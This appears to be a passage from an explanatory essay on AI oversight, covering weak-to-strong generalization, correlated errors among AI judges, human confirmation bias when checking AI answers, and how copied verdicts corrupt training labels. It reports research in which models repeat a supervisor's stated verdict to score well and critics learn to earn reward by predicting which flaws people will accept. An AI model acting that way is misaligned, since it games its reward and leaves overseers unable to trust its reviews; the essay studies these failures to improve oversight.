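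The students nearly always did better than their supervisors. On language tasks, students from the GPT-4 family recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. When predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, adding a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers raised recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

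The students still picked up some of their supervisors' errors, since a student's rate of agreement with its supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy. They picked up more errors when those errors were easier to predict. In a simplified test, a student that could reproduce its supervisor exactly hardly improved on it. When the labels were equally inaccurate but their errors were random, the student did much better than the labels.

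In the most relevant test for copying, Burns and colleagues put the weak label in the prompt by adding a sentence such as "I think this is correct" and asking what the student thought. The performance gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence term, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, though this varied a great deal between tasks. Because the stated opinion was also the training label, the student could get a perfect training score by repeating it. A visible verdict can remove nearly all the benefit of a stronger model when it also serves as the label.

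Burns and colleagues also warn that their ordinary results may be too optimistic about human supervision. Their student models were not good at imitating weak models, but future models will probably know a lot about how people think, which could make human supervisors easier to imitate.

Later theory ties the student's improvement to its disagreement with the teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives the relation as

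student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε),

where misfit measures how far the student's predictions differ from the teacher's labels and ε is a remainder term. A student that copies every label has no misfit and gains nothing. Disagreement helps only if the student keeps the right parts of the labels and drops the wrong ones. Most explanations of how it does this give the student some advantage over the teacher, such as greater capacity or training that stops before it has absorbed the teacher's errors, according to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026).

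For the same reason, a supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to its value. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) construct two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other. The student does worse when it can represent, and so learn, the supervisors' largest errors. Li and Cai also prove that, in general, no amount of unlabelled data can identify the best mix of supervisors, because comparing supervisors doesn't reveal an error they all share. A limited number of correct labels can supply the missing information.

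The best recent result comes from research done by AI agents. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods on small Qwen models and recovered 23% of the gap on a test of chat preferences. Nine Claude agents recovered 97% in 800 combined hours. One of the agents' methods sharply reduces the weight of any weak label that conflicts with a signal from the strong model's internal activity.

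The 97% does not mean that weak supervision alone is enough. The agents could submit as many solutions as they liked and learn each one's score, which the researchers calculated from correct labels. People supervising a superhuman system would have no such scores to guide their choice of method. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the better methods on Claude Sonnet 4.0 with their production training system, it improved the result by only half a point, which could be due to chance. They suspect they did not draw out the model's own judgment well enough.

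### When people check the AI

People can also fail to be independent. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) had 106 freelancers answer 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. They first estimated the probability of each answer. They then read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received research suggestions from GPT-4 for checking its answer.

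Participants with the suggestions were right 73% of the time and those without were right 74% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so both groups would have done at least as well by accepting every answer. After their research, participants in both groups became more confident on average in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as confirmation.

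The research had some value, since confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. The participants had good reason to defer, because their first estimates were barely better than a coin toss. Experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions for the questions GPT-4 got wrong would have helped a non-expert find the right answer. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against this kind of assistance for people who know little about the subject, and weaker evidence about experts.

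Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people working with a chatbot did better than either alone. On the factual questions, people who talked with the chatbot for longer were right less often, and accuracy was highest when they did not consult it at all. This suggests that many answered what they knew and accepted the chatbot's answer to the rest. Suppose someone knows 30% of the answers and would guess half of the rest correctly, and a chatbot is right 75% of the time on every kind of question. Alone, the person scores 65%. Together they score 30% + 0.7 × 75% = 82.5%, even though she catches none of the chatbot's errors on the questions she could not already answer. Once the chatbot can correctly answer every question she can, she no longer improves its score.

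A new oversight method should therefore do better than simply consulting the model. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which a method had done so with human judges and a leading model that chose for itself which answer to defend.

### Errors that models share without copying

A blind first pass prevents a reviewer from copying, but two reviewers can still make the same mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for how often. If the reviewers' error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong in a share of cases equal to

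*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If the engineer and the AI are each wrong in 10% of cases, the probability that both are wrong is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the AI copies 80% of the engineer's verdicts, ρ is 0.8 and they share 8.2 errors per 100 cases. Any other cause of the same correlation would produce as many shared errors.

Leading models often make the same errors even when they judge separately. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked three models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which of two replies was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time on one dataset, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, one reviewer in the 100-case example would catch only about four of the other's ten errors. Some of the shared errors may be mistakes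 in the answer key, which would make accurate judges appear wrong on the same cases.

The same study found that ten judges built from five smaller models had an average error correlation of 0.21. By the standard formula *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), they provided about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent judges. Both *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models share more of their errors.

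Using models from different companies may not reduce shared errors much. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests of 15 open models, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one method of reading the models' internal activity. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, because that share also depends on each model's own error rate.

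Gorbett and colleagues can prove that two models share some errors, without using correct labels, by giving both models a claim and its opposite. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. This check would probably miss copying, because a model that copies "no collapse" from a report can consistently deny that the lung has collapsed.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of AI judge agreed with each other more than with human labels. If AIs' errors are more like each other's than like people's, a person and an AI could check each other better than two AIs could. They would lose that advantage if the AI copied the person's verdict, because it would repeat the person's mistakes instead of catching them.

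### How copied verdicts become labels

Suppose the company uses the AI's reviews to correct the engineer's 100 verdicts before training its next model on them. The company keeps every verdict the AI agrees with, and an expert correctly resolves every disagreement.

| Result | Independent AI reviewer | AI that copies 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels that remain | 1 | 8.2 |
| Score of a new model that copies the engineer | 91% | 98.2% |
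| Score of a new model that is always right | 99% | 91.8% |

The independent reviewer's labels reward correct answers, but a new model scores higher on the copying reviewer's labels by copying the engineer than by being right. The company might also trust those labels more than the engineer's original verdicts, since two reviewers have apparently confirmed them. If it trained the next model on them and used that model to review the next set of verdicts, the problem would repeat.

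Errors can also enter the labels when people check an AI judge's scores. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes a common arrangement in which a person sees the judge's score and corrects it if necessary, and the developer feeds the corrections back into the judge. It cites an experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which people who saw a system's assessment before making their own usually went along with it, even when it was wrong. The judge then learns from labels that are recorded as human but partly repeat its own earlier scores.

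People can avoid this by grading a set of examples before they see any score, but the grading is slow, graders interpret complex criteria differently, and their standards shift while they work. But a small set may be enough. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a few trusted examples to measure the errors that judges share, and Li and Cai similarly use a few correct labels to choose between supervisors. Researchers have mostly studied the steps of this loop separately, so it is hard to predict how quickly errors would build up over several rounds.

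### Critics, debates and chains of review

An AI critic looks for flaws in a piece of work and describes them to a person. If the critic sees that an engineer has approved a change, it may stop looking, as some models did when a tool's output falsely indicated that a safety check was in place. Hiding the approval would prevent this, but a related problem could still arise in training. If people reward the criticisms that convince them, a critic can earn reward by predicting which flaws they will accept, and never learn to report real flaws that they would wrongly dismiss.

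Debate offers some protection because two AI debaters defend opposite answers, so one of them must argue against the earlier verdict. The judge can still favour that verdict. Recchia and colleagues note that the ideal judge would start out neutral and not know which answer the model prefers. Earlier studies found that judges did better with debate than with a single AI adviser, but the adviser in those studies had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Trusting it was therefore a much worse strategy than trusting a real model that is usually right. Both debaters may also fail to mention the decisive flaw if they share a blind spot.

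A company might instead add more reviewers. Suppose several AIs review each of the 100 changes in turn after seeing the engineer's verdict, and a change goes to an expert if any of them objects. An independent reviewer misses 10% of the engineer's errors, so three together miss only 0.1%. A reviewer that copies 80% of her verdicts misses 82% of her errors, so three together miss 0.82³, or 55%. It would take 12 such reviewers to catch as many errors as one independent reviewer, and together they would raise about 19 false alarms instead of nine. Real models would probably do worse, since this calculation assumes that the reviewers never share errors of their own. Someone who sees 12 approvals might still think the change is almost certainly safe.

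### When deference is right

Deferring to the human verdict makes the most sense when people are more reliable than the AI. In those cases, an independent AI reviewer raises many false alarms for each error it finds, and someone has to investigate every disagreement.

| Engineer's accuracy | AI's accuracy | Disagreements per 100 cases | Engineer's errors exposed | Checks per error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
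| 90% | 90% | 18 | 9 | 2 |
| 90% | 70% | 34 | 7 | 5 |
| 99% | 70% | 30.4 | 0.7 | 43 |

In the last row, independent review is worth the effort only if missing an error is worse than doing about 43 checks. A flaw that exposes patients' records might meet that threshold, but a misspelled menu item would not.

A less accurate AI can still be useful when a person makes the final decision. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments in which people worked with an AI. When the people were better judges than the AI, the two together generally did better than either alone. When the AI was better, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone.

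The argument for deference is weakest in scalable oversight, which concerns tasks that people can't judge reliably. But a developer may have to train the AI on tasks where people are usually right, because only those tasks have trustworthy labels. An AI that always defers and one that defers only to reliable people would behave almost identically on those tasks. To tell the two apart, the developer needs cases where people are wrong and the answer is known. Knowing when the model has the right answer would also help, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) treats this as central to improving weak supervision.
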